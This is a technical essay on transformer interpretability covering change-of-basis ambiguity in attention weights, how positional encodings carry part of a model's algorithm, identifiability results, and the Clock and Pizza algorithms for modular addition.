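Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. A matrix $A$ can pass through it only if $\sigma(Az) = A\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. Reordering the neurons meets this condition, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) notes, but rotation does not. For example, ReLU, a common choice of $\sigma$, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45°, we get $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. Adjusting the weights can't remove this difference. The same limit applies to *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make language models easier to compress.

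This makes an MLP neuron better defined than a coordinate of a key or of the residual stream. With ReLU, a neuron's input can still be multiplied by a positive constant and its output divided by the same constant, but mixing the neuron with others in its layer changes the function. The neuron may still not represent anything a person would recognise.

Rotary positional encodings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, remove most of the freedom in $R$. The score now depends on a rotation $\Theta_\Delta$ set by the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens, and this rotation sits between the two matrices that have to cancel:

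$$q^\top R^\top\, \Theta_\Delta\, R^{-\top} k$$

They cancel at every distance only if $R^\top$ commutes with all the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ does not commute with all of them. Suppose the distance between the tokens rotates the key by 90°. The original key $(3,1)$ becomes $(-1,3)$, and its dot product with the original query $(1,2)$ happens to be 5 again. But the altered key $(1.5,2)$ becomes $(-2,1.5)$, and its dot product with the altered query $(2,1)$ is $-2.5$.

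Under conditions much like those of the theorem without RoPE, Tran and colleagues prove that the only remaining options within each pair of coordinates are to rotate and to rescale both coordinates equally. A head of size 128 therefore has 128 free numbers in $R$ instead of 16,384. Many models also let several heads share one set of keys, so those heads must also share one $R$. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts 1,024 free numbers on the query-key side of a layer with 32 such heads in eight groups, compared with 524,288 for a basic layer of the same size. RoPE doesn't affect the value and output matrices, so they keep their full freedom within each head or group.

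### What one can safely compare

A quantity that changes when the basis changes is a fact about one way of writing the network down. The table shows what happens to some common ones, for a model without RoPE:

| Quantity | New basis inside a head | Rotated residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ or $W_K$ alone | changes | changes |
| Angle between two keys | changes | stays the same |
| Angle between two residual stream vectors | stays the same | stays the same |
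| QK product $W_Q^\top W_K$, OV product $W_O W_V$ | stays the same | changes, but keeps its singular values |
| $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$ and $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ | stays the same | stays the same |

The QK and OV products are enough to compare two heads in the same model. Comparing heads from different models requires either a rotation that aligns the two residual streams or the full products in the last row. This is a good reason to prefer the token-to-token tables that Elhage and colleagues use, which don't depend on any arbitrary basis. With RoPE there is one QK product for each distance, $W_Q^\top \Theta_\Delta W_K$, and *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) treats this family of products as the basis-independent description of a head.

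Tran and colleagues used the QK and OV products to compare separately trained attention layers. They started from pairs of identical six-layer networks, reset the first attention layer in each, and retrained only that layer. Both networks worked well, but averaging their weights produced a network with much higher loss than either. Matching the heads by their QK and OV products, without aligning the bases inside them, still left 62–91% of this extra loss, depending on the dataset. Aligning the bases as well reduced it to 7–11%, so most of the apparent difference between the two layers came from their coordinates. When entire networks were retrained on large datasets, no alignment they tried removed the extra loss. Those networks may differ in more than their coordinates, or the right alignment may be hard to find.

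Published analyses sometimes rely on quantities that fail this test. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss KeyDiff, a memory-saving method that uses the cosine similarity between stored keys to decide which to discard. They don't dispute that the method may work well in practice. But two sets of weights for the same function could lead it to discard different tokens, so cosines between keys can't explain what the head computes. This is also true with RoPE, because the rescalings that RoPE still allows change the angles between keys.

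One objection is that training produces a particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are real facts about the model that people use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such facts are about the weights and the training procedure, and that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion should check whether the same angles appear in other training runs. That seems right, but few studies make this check.

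The same distinction applies to probes and steering vectors. If the activations change from $h$ to $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ (added to the activations to alter behaviour) must change to $Av$, while the weights $w$ of a linear probe must change to $A^{-\top}w$ to keep $w\cdot h$ the same. Probe weights and steering vectors therefore transform differently, as queries and keys do, and the cosine between them depends on the choice of basis. Rotations preserve this cosine because $A^{-\top} = A$, so the comparison is reasonable in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, but it is arbitrary inside an attention head.

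### When features outnumber dimensions

Even the matrix products that stay the same under every change of basis can be hard to interpret. A language model with 50,000 tokens and vectors of a few thousand numbers can't give each token its own independent direction. The same is true of features, the properties of the input that a network represents. Packing more features into a space than it has dimensions is called superposition.

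Take four features in a plane, with directions at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Suppose a head copies its input unchanged, so its OV product is the identity, and suppose the output side uses the same four directions. The effect of the first feature on the four output scores is then

$$(1,\ 0.71,\ 0,\ -0.71)$$

The head only copies, and the other entries in this row appear because the directions overlap. A reader might wrongly conclude from them that the head also promotes the second feature and suppresses the fourth. A real token table has the same problem on a larger scale. If the head has size 64, the 2.5 billion entries form a matrix of rank at most 64, so the entries can't vary independently. Some reflect the head's function and others are side effects, and the table doesn't show which are which.

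The number of features active at once determines whether they can be recovered. In the example, if only one feature is ever active, the activation lies on one of four lines through the origin, and the line shows which feature it is. If two can be active together, every point in the plane could come from several combinations of features. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove a general version of this result for networks trained as classifiers. If at most $k$ features are active at a time, and any $2k$ of the underlying directions are linearly independent, then an optimally trained network preserves enough information to identify the individual features. This offers some theoretical support for sparse autoencoders, small networks that break each activation down into a few active features.

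The theorem also requires that the labels depend on the features only through a limited number of combinations, and that the network have at least that many dimensions. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally not linear in the features. In their test with eight combinations, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at widths 2, 4 and 6, and both came close to a perfect fit at widths 8 and 10. So superposition can be harmless if features are sparse enough, but nobody can check those conditions directly in a language model because its true features are unknown.

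### What the output matrix adds

The unembedding $W_U$ is also ambiguous, because adding the same vector to every row changes no prediction. For any given input, this adds the same constant $c$ to every logit, which multiplies every $\exp(\ell_i)$ by $e^c$, and that factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. For example, logits of $(2,1,0)$ and $(12,11,10)$ give the same probabilities. Saying that a head "raises the score of 7" is therefore meaningful only if we specify which other tokens 7 gains on.

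This also affects the table $W_U W_O W_V W_E$. Adding the same vector to every row of $W_U$ can change the table's eigenvalues, including the share of positive ones, which Elhage and colleagues took as a sign of copying. Subtracting the average logit before computing the eigenvalues removes the ambiguity. The softmax inside attention behaves in the same way, so only differences between the keys available to one query matter.

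The unembedding can also carry out the last step of an algorithm. In the "3 + 4 =" example, the head's output is the average, 3.5, along a direction $u$. Suppose the final vector is $(3.5, 1)$, where the 1 is a constant, and suppose the row of the unembedding for each number $c$ is $(4c, -c^2)$. The logit is then

$$\ell_c = 14c - c^2 = 49 - (c-7)^2$$

This is 49 for $c=7$, 48 for 6 and 8, and lower for every other number. The network gives the right answer without any MLP, and no vector before the unembedding equals the row for "7". The head supplies half the sum, and the unembedding doubles it and finds the nearest whole number.

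The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer, as if the network stopped there, to see which tokens would score highest. The arithmetic is sound up to normalisation, because the middle vector is one term in the final sum and any rotation of the stream cancels against the unembedding. But the method assumes that middle layers already encode their results in the directions that the unembedding uses. If a layer stores its result along one direction and a later layer moves it to another, the lens will miss the result at the earlier layer even though it is present. Yao and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that find a direction at one layer and reuse it at another merely because both layers have the same number of coordinates.

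A variant called the tuned lens trains a linear map, plus an offset, for each layer to make the resulting predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This can correct for a difference in directions. But the map may also perform some of the computation of the layers it skips, so a good match at layer 10 doesn't prove that the model has computed its answer by then.

### When outputs determine the final vectors

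The changes discussed so far leave the outputs unaffected. There are also theorems about how much the outputs determine. They concern identifiability, the property that the evidence singles out one explanation. If $f(x)$ is the final vector that a model produces from input $x$, just before the unembedding, and $g(y)$ is the unembedding's row for token $y$, then the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$.

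Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that if two models of the same width give the same probabilities for every input, their final vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map. The proof is short. Take two tokens $a$ and $b$ and compare the logarithm of their probability ratio in the two models. The normalising sums cancel, which leaves

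$$(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x) = (g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x)$$

If the vectors have $m$ numbers, collect $m$ such pairs of tokens and make the differences the columns of two square matrices, $L$ and $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = A\,f(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top$$

The differences between unembedding rows change by $A^{-\top}$, just as keys do when queries change by $R$.

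The diversity condition requires the matrices to be invertible. This takes at least $m+1$ tokens whose rows point in enough different directions. Language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand numbers), but small arithmetic networks often don't. The example network has 21 tokens and a width of 128, so its rows give at most 20 independent differences, which is too few. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to some of the toy models that researchers understand best.

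*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. The outputs then determine, up to an invertible linear map, only the part of the final vector that affects differences between logits. In the example, this part has at most 20 dimensions. The other 108 or more could contain anything, including complicated nonlinear functions of the input, without affecting the probabilities. A probe might therefore find a quantity there that doesn't influence the answer.

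Marconato and colleagues also asked which linear structures two models with identical probabilities must share. Suppose a linear function of the final vector for a text predicts how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?". If this structure lies within the part of the vector that affects the logits, then either all models with those probabilities have it or none do. This may be one reason researchers keep finding similar linear patterns in different language models. But the result applies only to models with the same vocabulary and exactly the same predictions, and real models never agree exactly.

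Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, constructed pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily similar but whose final vectors are not linearly related. Both models place their inputs in clusters, one near the unembedding row for each answer, but the second model shuffles which clusters are neighbours. Lengthening the unembedding rows pushes the probability of the right answer close to 1 in both models. The shuffle then affects only the tiny probabilities of wrong answers, so the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of disagreement, shrinks towards zero. They observed something similar in image classifiers that had been trained normally and performed about equally well.

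A stricter measure, the distance between logits, does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two models' logits are close on average, after subtracting the mean logit, then their final vectors are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence implies close logits only when no probability falls below some minimum $\tau$, and the squared logit distance is then at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million, which makes the bound of little practical use for language models.

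None of these theorems concerns how a model computes its final vector. The function $f$ can have any number of layers and any architecture. If a network that carries digits and a network that combines an estimate with a last digit gave identical probabilities, the parts of their final vectors that affect the logits would be equal up to a linear map, even though the networks use different algorithms.

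These changes of basis alter how the algorithm is described, but not the algorithm itself. After any of them, the "=" position in the example still puts half its attention on "3" and half on "4", the same information still moves between the same positions, and each later step still has a counterpart that does the same job. This holds because the maps are linear and the neighbouring weights absorb them exactly; nonlinear alignment maps don't guarantee it. But the third coordinate of the key can represent the size of the number in one set of weights and not in another that implements the same steps, so nobody can establish the algorithm by reading $W_K$ alone.

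## How positional encodings carry part of the algorithm

Changing how a transformer receives the order of its tokens may change its algorithm, unlike a change of basis. Attention on its own ignores order, because a head compares and averages vectors without using their positions. If every position can attend to every other, shuffling the input only shuffles the outputs in the same way, as *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains. A network that pools those outputs into one answer could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) lists two common remedies, masks and positional encodings. Most language models use both, with a causal mask that stops each position from attending to later ones.

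### Ways to supply position

The original transformer added a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token embedding. For each of several frequencies $\omega$, the vector for position $t$ contains the pair $(\sin\omega t, \cos\omega t)$. The dot product of the pairs for positions $t$ and $j$ is $\cos\omega(t-j)$, which depends only on the distance between them. Shifting the position by a fixed number of steps is also a linear operation on these vectors, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes. GPT-2 also adds position vectors, but their values are learned during training. In both designs, the first layer receives the token embedding plus the position vector, $x_t = e_t + p_t$.

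Rotary encodings (RoPE) rotate queries and keys instead, and add nothing to the residual stream. If a query and a key are both $(1,0)$ before rotation and each step of distance adds 30° to the angle between them, their score is 1 at distance zero, 0.87 at distance one, 0.5 at distance two and 0 at distance three. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) calls RoPE the industry standard for large language models. ALiBi lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the query and the key. Some transformers have no positional encoding (NoPE).

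### Four terms in one attention score

When a model adds position vectors to the embeddings, the score between two tokens splits into four parts. Writing $M$ for the QK product $W_Q^\top W_K$,

$$(e_t+p_t)^\top M\,(e_j+p_j) = \underbrace{e_t^\top M e_j}_{\text{content–content}} + \underbrace{e_t^\top M p_j}_{\text{content–position}} + \underbrace{p_t^\top M e_j}_{\text{position–content}} + \underbrace{p_t^\top M p_j}_{\text{position–position}}$$

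The first word of each label refers to the query and the second to the key. In the "3 + 4 =" example, suppose the scores from "=" to the four tokens are 5, 0, 5 and 0. The softmax then puts 49.7% of the attention on each number and 0.3% on each symbol. Any of the four terms could supply the fives, and each would amount to a different rule:

| Term | Rule | Tokens attended to in "3 4 + =" | Tokens attended to in "3 + 4 + 5 =" |
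|---|---|---|---|
| Content–content | "=" attends to numbers | 3 and 4 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Content–position | "=" attends to positions 1 and 3 | 3 and + | 3 and 4 |
| Position–content | position 4 attends to numbers | 3 and 4 | all equally |
| Position–position | position 4 attends to positions 1 and 3 | 3 and + | all equally |

The last two rules apply only to position 4, so they give "=" no preference when it is at position 6. On sums like "$a$ + $b$ =", all four rules produce the same attention pattern, and a mixture, such as 2 points from content and 3 from position, would too. The attention weights on these sums therefore cannot show which rule the head follows, but testing unusual inputs like those in the table can.

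The split is also partly arbitrary. Adding a vector $c$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves each $x_t$ unchanged, so the network computes the same function, but the score divides differently among the four terms. For example, suppose the vectors have a single entry and $M = 1$. If the query has content 1 and position 1, and the key has content 2 and position 1, the score is $2 \times 3 = 6$. The content–content term contributes 2, content–position 1, position–content 2 and position–position 1. With $c = 1$, the contents become 2 and 3 and the positions become 0, so the content–content term contributes all 6.

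The softmax depends only on differences between keys, and $e_j - e_k$ stays the same when both embeddings shift by $c$. We can therefore determine whether a head's attention favors one key over another because of its content or its position. Separating the effects of content and position on the query side requires a convention, such as making the position vectors average to zero.

The expansion also omits biases, which can matter. Many heads in GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) links this to the query bias, a constant vector that each head adds to every query. The bias aligns with the positional part of the key at the first position and points away from the positional part at other positions. Because the bias is constant, this component of the score doesn't depend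 on the current token.

RoPE does not allow the four-way split, because position changes how contents match. Suppose a head's query is $(1,0)$ and the keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With no rotation, the head attends more to $(1,0)$. If both keys are three positions away and the encoding rotates them 90° clockwise, the head attends more to the key that was originally $(0,1)$. So a description of what such a head matches may hold only at certain distances.

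The amount of training data can determine whether training favours a positional rule or a content-based one for the same task. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analysed one attention layer learning from two-token sentences. The target combined a content-based attention pattern with a fixed positional one. The paper's equations had two solutions, one that used the position vectors and one that largely ignored them. The positional solution had the lower training loss when there was little training data, but the content-based solution had the lower loss once the amount of data passed a threshold.

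Simulations agreed with this, but Cui and colleagues had to start training close to each solution. From random starts, the layer could reach either solution or get stuck elsewhere. The two solutions are also different approximations to the target, whereas the four rules in the table give identical answers on ordinary sums.

### Separating position from context

After the first layer, the vectors are no longer simple sums of a token and a position. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, therefore separate the two by averaging. They run a model on thousands of text sequences and write the activation at position $t$ of sequence $c$ as

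$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all positions and sequences, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over sequence $c$ minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains, including information about individual tokens.

In GPT-2, the position parts lie close to a space of about 11 dimensions, where they trace a smooth curve, often a spiral. They are also nearly at right angles to the context parts, with an average cosine of 0.05 between the two, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. This suggests that attention can handle position and context more or less separately.

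The separation is weaker in Meta's Llama 2, where the average cosine on the same web text is 0.19. The position part is also much smaller, with a relative size of 0.14 compared with 0.84 in GPT-2. RoPE probably explains some of this difference, since it adds no position vector to the residual stream.

Song and Zhong also used their decomposition to split attention scores into position and non-position terms in the two-head copying circuit that predicts C after A B C A B. The position–position term accounted for attention to neighbouring tokens. Matching a token with an earlier copy of itself depended on the non-position terms, so this step does not rely on a memorised distance.

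Averaging activations at each position can mislead when the input has a fixed format. In sums like "3 + 4 =", position 2 always contains "+", so the average activation there includes the embedding of "+" as well as the position vector. The method would count both as position, so a head that responds only to "+" would seem to respond to position. This is less of a problem in natural text, where almost any token can appear at almost any position.

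Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on additions of varying length, and its positional components jumped abruptly instead of forming a smooth curve. The ten lowest frequencies explained about half of the pattern of similarities between positions, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. The transformer scored above 99% on sums like those in training but below 20% on average for numbers with fewer than five digits. Song and Zhong suspect that the jumps cause this failure, but they did not test this by intervening.

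### Position without an encoding

A transformer with a causal mask can still use position without positional encodings, because the mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains this with the sequences a b c and b a c. In a one-layer model, the last position attends to the same three vectors in both sequences, so it produces the same average. In a two-layer model, the first layer's output at position 1 depends only on a in the first sequence and only on b in the second. The second layer can attend to that output from position 3, so it can distinguish the two orders. In 2019, Irie and colleagues trained language models of up to 112 layers without positional encodings.

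A simple attention head can compute a token's position exactly. Suppose the start token has the value 1, all other tokens have the value 0, and the head spreads its attention evenly. At position $N$, the head outputs $1/N$, which later layers can use. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a programmer's account of setting a network's weights by hand, describes this method.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes the similarity between nearby vectors as another source of position information. Each output of a causal head averages the value vectors up to its position, so neighbouring outputs average nearly the same set. If the head attends evenly and the value vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the outputs at positions $m$ and $n$ (with $m<n$)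 is $\sqrt{m/n}$. That is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, 0.82 for 4 and 6, and 0.5 for 4 and 16.

They tested this in six-layer networks on four tasks that depend on order, such as reversing a number. Their score measures how often the nearer of two earlier positions has the more similar vector, with 0.5 expected by chance. In untrained networks, the score was about 0.5 for the token embeddings and 0.98 after one layer. In trained networks, it was 0.89 after the first layer and 0.82 after the last. Chi and colleagues had earlier hypothesized that position shows up in the variance of each vector's entries, because averaging over more tokens reduces that variance. In trained networks, the corresponding score for variance fell to 0.61 by the last layer.

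Neither signal is precise enough to fully explain how the networks represent position. Zuo and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's position from different features. The best probe used the similarity between the token's vector and the last vector, but in the later layers its typical error was still about four positions in a 32-token input. Some of the networks solved order-dependent tasks perfectly, so they must also represent position in some other way. The probes also don't show that the networks use the similarities.

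A network without a positional encoding has to compute the positional information that other networks receive as input, and this takes at least one layer. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) argues that transformers without encodings are still Turing complete, even if each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. This means that they can in principle run any computer program, given enough computation.

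### When the encoding does part of the work

Addition of long numbers shows how much an encoding can contribute. Transformers often learn to add numbers of the lengths they trained on and fail on longer ones. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, attribute this to a reliance on positional information that works only for short numbers. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, changed the position numbers so that digits with the same place value share one. They also padded the shorter number with zeros and reversed the answer. For 653 + 49 = 702, the network receives the following (leaving out the start and end markers):

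| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The numbering starts at a random value in each training example, so training covers all the position vectors.

One-layer models trained on sums of up to 30 digits got more than 95% of 200-digit sums completely right. Models trained on up to 10 digits managed 70-digit sums. Models without positional encodings, or with ordinary position numbers starting at a random value, did not generalise well to longer sums. Cho and colleagues also tried an older method that puts matching letters in front of matching digits. The letters contain the same information about which digits belong together, but even six-layer models with these hints got no further than 50 digits. It therefore matters whether the model receives this information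 in the position vectors or as extra tokens.

The attention patterns in a trained one-layer model suggest how it adds. To predict the 7 in the answer above, one head attends to the two digits with position number 6, whose sum is $6+0=6$. The other head attends to the three digits numbered 7, which are 5, 4 and the answer digit 0. Since $5+4=9$ but the answer digit is 0, a carry must have come in and another must go out. Adding the outgoing carry to 6 gives 7. Cho and colleagues proved that one layer with two heads can add this way, and by their formula, vectors of width 64 suffice for numbers with more than 8 million digits. They inferred the trained model's method from its attention patterns, which resemble this construction, and not from interventions.

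Papailiopoulos, who runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, divides addition into aligning digits, adding each pair and passing on carries. The smallest hand-built entry has 10 parameters. It uses a rotary encoding that repeats every 19 tokens to align the digits, and the rest of the network does the adding. The contest's rules do not count fixed encodings as parameters, so the total of 10 leaves out the encoding.

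In a 36-parameter entry, the positional encoding supplies the place values. Its ALiBi penalty is $\log 10$ per token, so the weight on the last "+" or "=" falls by a factor of ten with each further digit. A count of "ten parameters" therefore covers only part of what the network needs for addition.

Positional vectors can also store the answer to a problem. Learning With Errors (LWE) is a hard mathematical problem on which much of post-quantum cryptography rests. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, set it out as follows. There is a secret list of numbers $s$, and an attacker sees many random lists $a$, each with a value

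$$b = a\cdot s + \epsilon \pmod q$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. If $s = (0,1,0,1)$, $a = (5,2,7,3)$ and $q = 11$, then $a \cdot s = 5$, and an error of 1 gives $b = 6$. A transformer trains to predict $b$ from $a$ with the same secret throughout. Each coordinate of $a$ is one token, and a learned position vector marks which coordinate it is. Whether a coordinate counts towards the sum depends only on its position, so the position vectors are a natural place for the secret.

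In *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?* (ICML 2026), Saxena and Lauter examined their networks with probes, interventions and dimensionality reduction. The networks almost never predicted $b$ exactly, yet their positional embeddings implicitly contained the secret. When Saxena and Lauter added a penalty that pushes entries of these embeddings towards zero, they could read the secret directly from the weights.

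The noise $\epsilon$ partly explains the low accuracy. If it has a standard deviation of 3, as in the data of Alfarano and colleagues, its most likely value occurs only about 13% of the time, so even someone who knew the secret could not guess $b$ exactly more often than that. Rough predictions can still reveal the secret, because adding $q/2$ to one coordinate of $a$ shifts $b$ by $q/2$ if that coordinate of a binary secret is 1 and leaves $b$ unchanged if it is 0. Output accuracy alone would therefore not have shown what the network had learned. The position vectors hold a crucial input to the calculation, while multiplying and adding modulo $q$ remain separate steps.

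### "The same algorithm, minus bookkeeping"

Simplified models sometimes leave out positional encodings. One defence is that this removes only bookkeeping and leaves the algorithm the same. That is reasonable for some tasks. For example, the order of 3 and 4 doesn't affect their sum, so a head that attends to numbers by content can work without position vectors. Even when order matters, a deep causal model can reconstruct it without them.

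Song and Zhong found that position and content vectors are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2, which also supports analysing content separately from position. If the cross terms between them are small, the attention score is roughly a content term plus a position term. The softmax exponentiates that sum, so each unnormalised attention weight is a content factor times a position factor. Dropping the position factor changes the weights but preserves the rule for matching contents.

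The copying circuit shows the limits of this argument. Its second head matches contents, but its first head must find the previous token, and in GPT-2 attention to neighbours comes from the position–position term. By Irie's argument, the first layer of a model without a positional encoding receives only an unordered set of earlier tokens, so it can't reliably single out the previous one. A two-layer model without an encoding therefore can't build this circuit in the usual way. It may copy by another method, or a deeper model may first work out position in an extra layer, but either change adds or replaces steps in the algorithm.

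Treating position as bookkeeping is harder to defend for addition and LWE. A one-layer model without a positional encoding must give the same first output for "12 + 30 =" and "21 + 03 =", because they contain the same tokens and end in the same one. Cho and colleagues calculate that such a model can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right. In LWE, the information the attacker wants depends on position, and the networks are encoders, which normally have no causal mask to reveal the order. Without position vectors, such a network could not distinguish $(5,2,7,3)$ from $(2,5,3,7)$, although with the secret above the correct values before noise are 5 and 1.

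Even when models with and without positional encodings succeed at a task, they may differ on new inputs. Nevermann and Gros trained eight-layer transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Models with RoPE, with ALiBi and with no encoding were all accurate within that range, but they had learned different functions. At other delays, the models without an encoding did best and those with RoPE did worst, even though the total input length stayed the same.

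Finding the right source token is most of what a copying task requires, so the positional encoding carries part of the algorithm even if the models all use the same copying steps and differ only in how well they measure distance. Nevermann and Gros suspect that measuring distance is the bottleneck. Leaving out the encoding doesn't always help, since models without one did badly on the long sums tested by Cho and colleagues.

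The case for studying a model without positional encodings is strongest when the answer does not depend on order, or when tests on the full model show that position has little effect on the relevant heads. For added position vectors, researchers can compare the four terms of the attention score. For RoPE, they can hold the query and key contents fixed and vary the distance. If this changes which token a head attends to most, distance is part of the head's rule, and researchers need separate evidence that a model without positional encodings follows the same steps.

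## Modular addition: when do two networks use the same algorithm?

To show that two models follow the same steps, researchers need a standard for what counts as the same. They have argued about this most over modular addition, a task that small transformers can solve perfectly. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported two different algorithms in nearly identical transformers. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two of those transformers and concluded that they use the same one. Both groups have good evidence, and much of their disagreement is about what an algorithm is.

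### The Clock

Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12. Eight hours after 6 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Each hour is 30° on the clock face, so 8 hours is 240° and 6 hours is 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

A network can store each number as a point on a circle. For a modulus $p$ and a whole-number frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/p$ and embed $a$ as

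$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$$

On the clock face, $p=12$, $k=1$ and $w$ is 30°. The network can find the point for the sum by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

The unembedding then takes the dot product of this point with the point for each possible answer $c$, which gives the logit

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

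For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the Clock.

With a larger modulus, one circle separates the answers poorly. At $p=113$ and $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. A network can separate them better by adding the scores from several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found five in their network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

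Nanda and colleagues also found that the matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits has almost exactly ten active directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along each of those directions, $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$ explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity.

Together with the ablations described earlier, this is strong evidence that the network computes the point for $a+b$ and reads the answer from it. How the network does the multiplication is less clear. Nanda and colleagues attributed it to the attention and MLP layers together. Two of the four attention heads approximately computed products of sines and cosines, while the other two mainly enlarged the embeddings.

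### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and tested the effect of preventing attention from multiplying. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add its inputs. Both models learned circular embeddings and solved the task.

Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives their midpoint. By the standard identities for sums of sines and cosines,

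$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a+b$, at a distance from the centre that depends on $a-b$. On a clock face, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both make 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, at 0.87 of the radius, while the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, on the rim at 1. Each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza.

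To turn a slice into an answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, since 1 and 7 o'clock must both lead to 2. Absolute values can do this approximately, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons make an absolute value, as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If the midpoint is $(x,y)$, the network can compute

$$u = |x|-|y|, \qquad v = \frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}$$

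For 8 + 6, the midpoint is $(-0.75,-0.43)$, so $u=0.32$ and $v=0.61$. This vector points at about 63°, and the nearest hour is 2, at 60°. Comparing $(u,v)$ with the point for each answer gives approximately

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by an extra factor. For 8 + 6 the factor is $\cos 30° = 0.87$, so the right answer still has the highest logit. For 1 + 7 it is $\cos 90° = 0$, so every answer gets a logit of zero. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, so nothing computed from the midpoint alone could distinguish the two sums.

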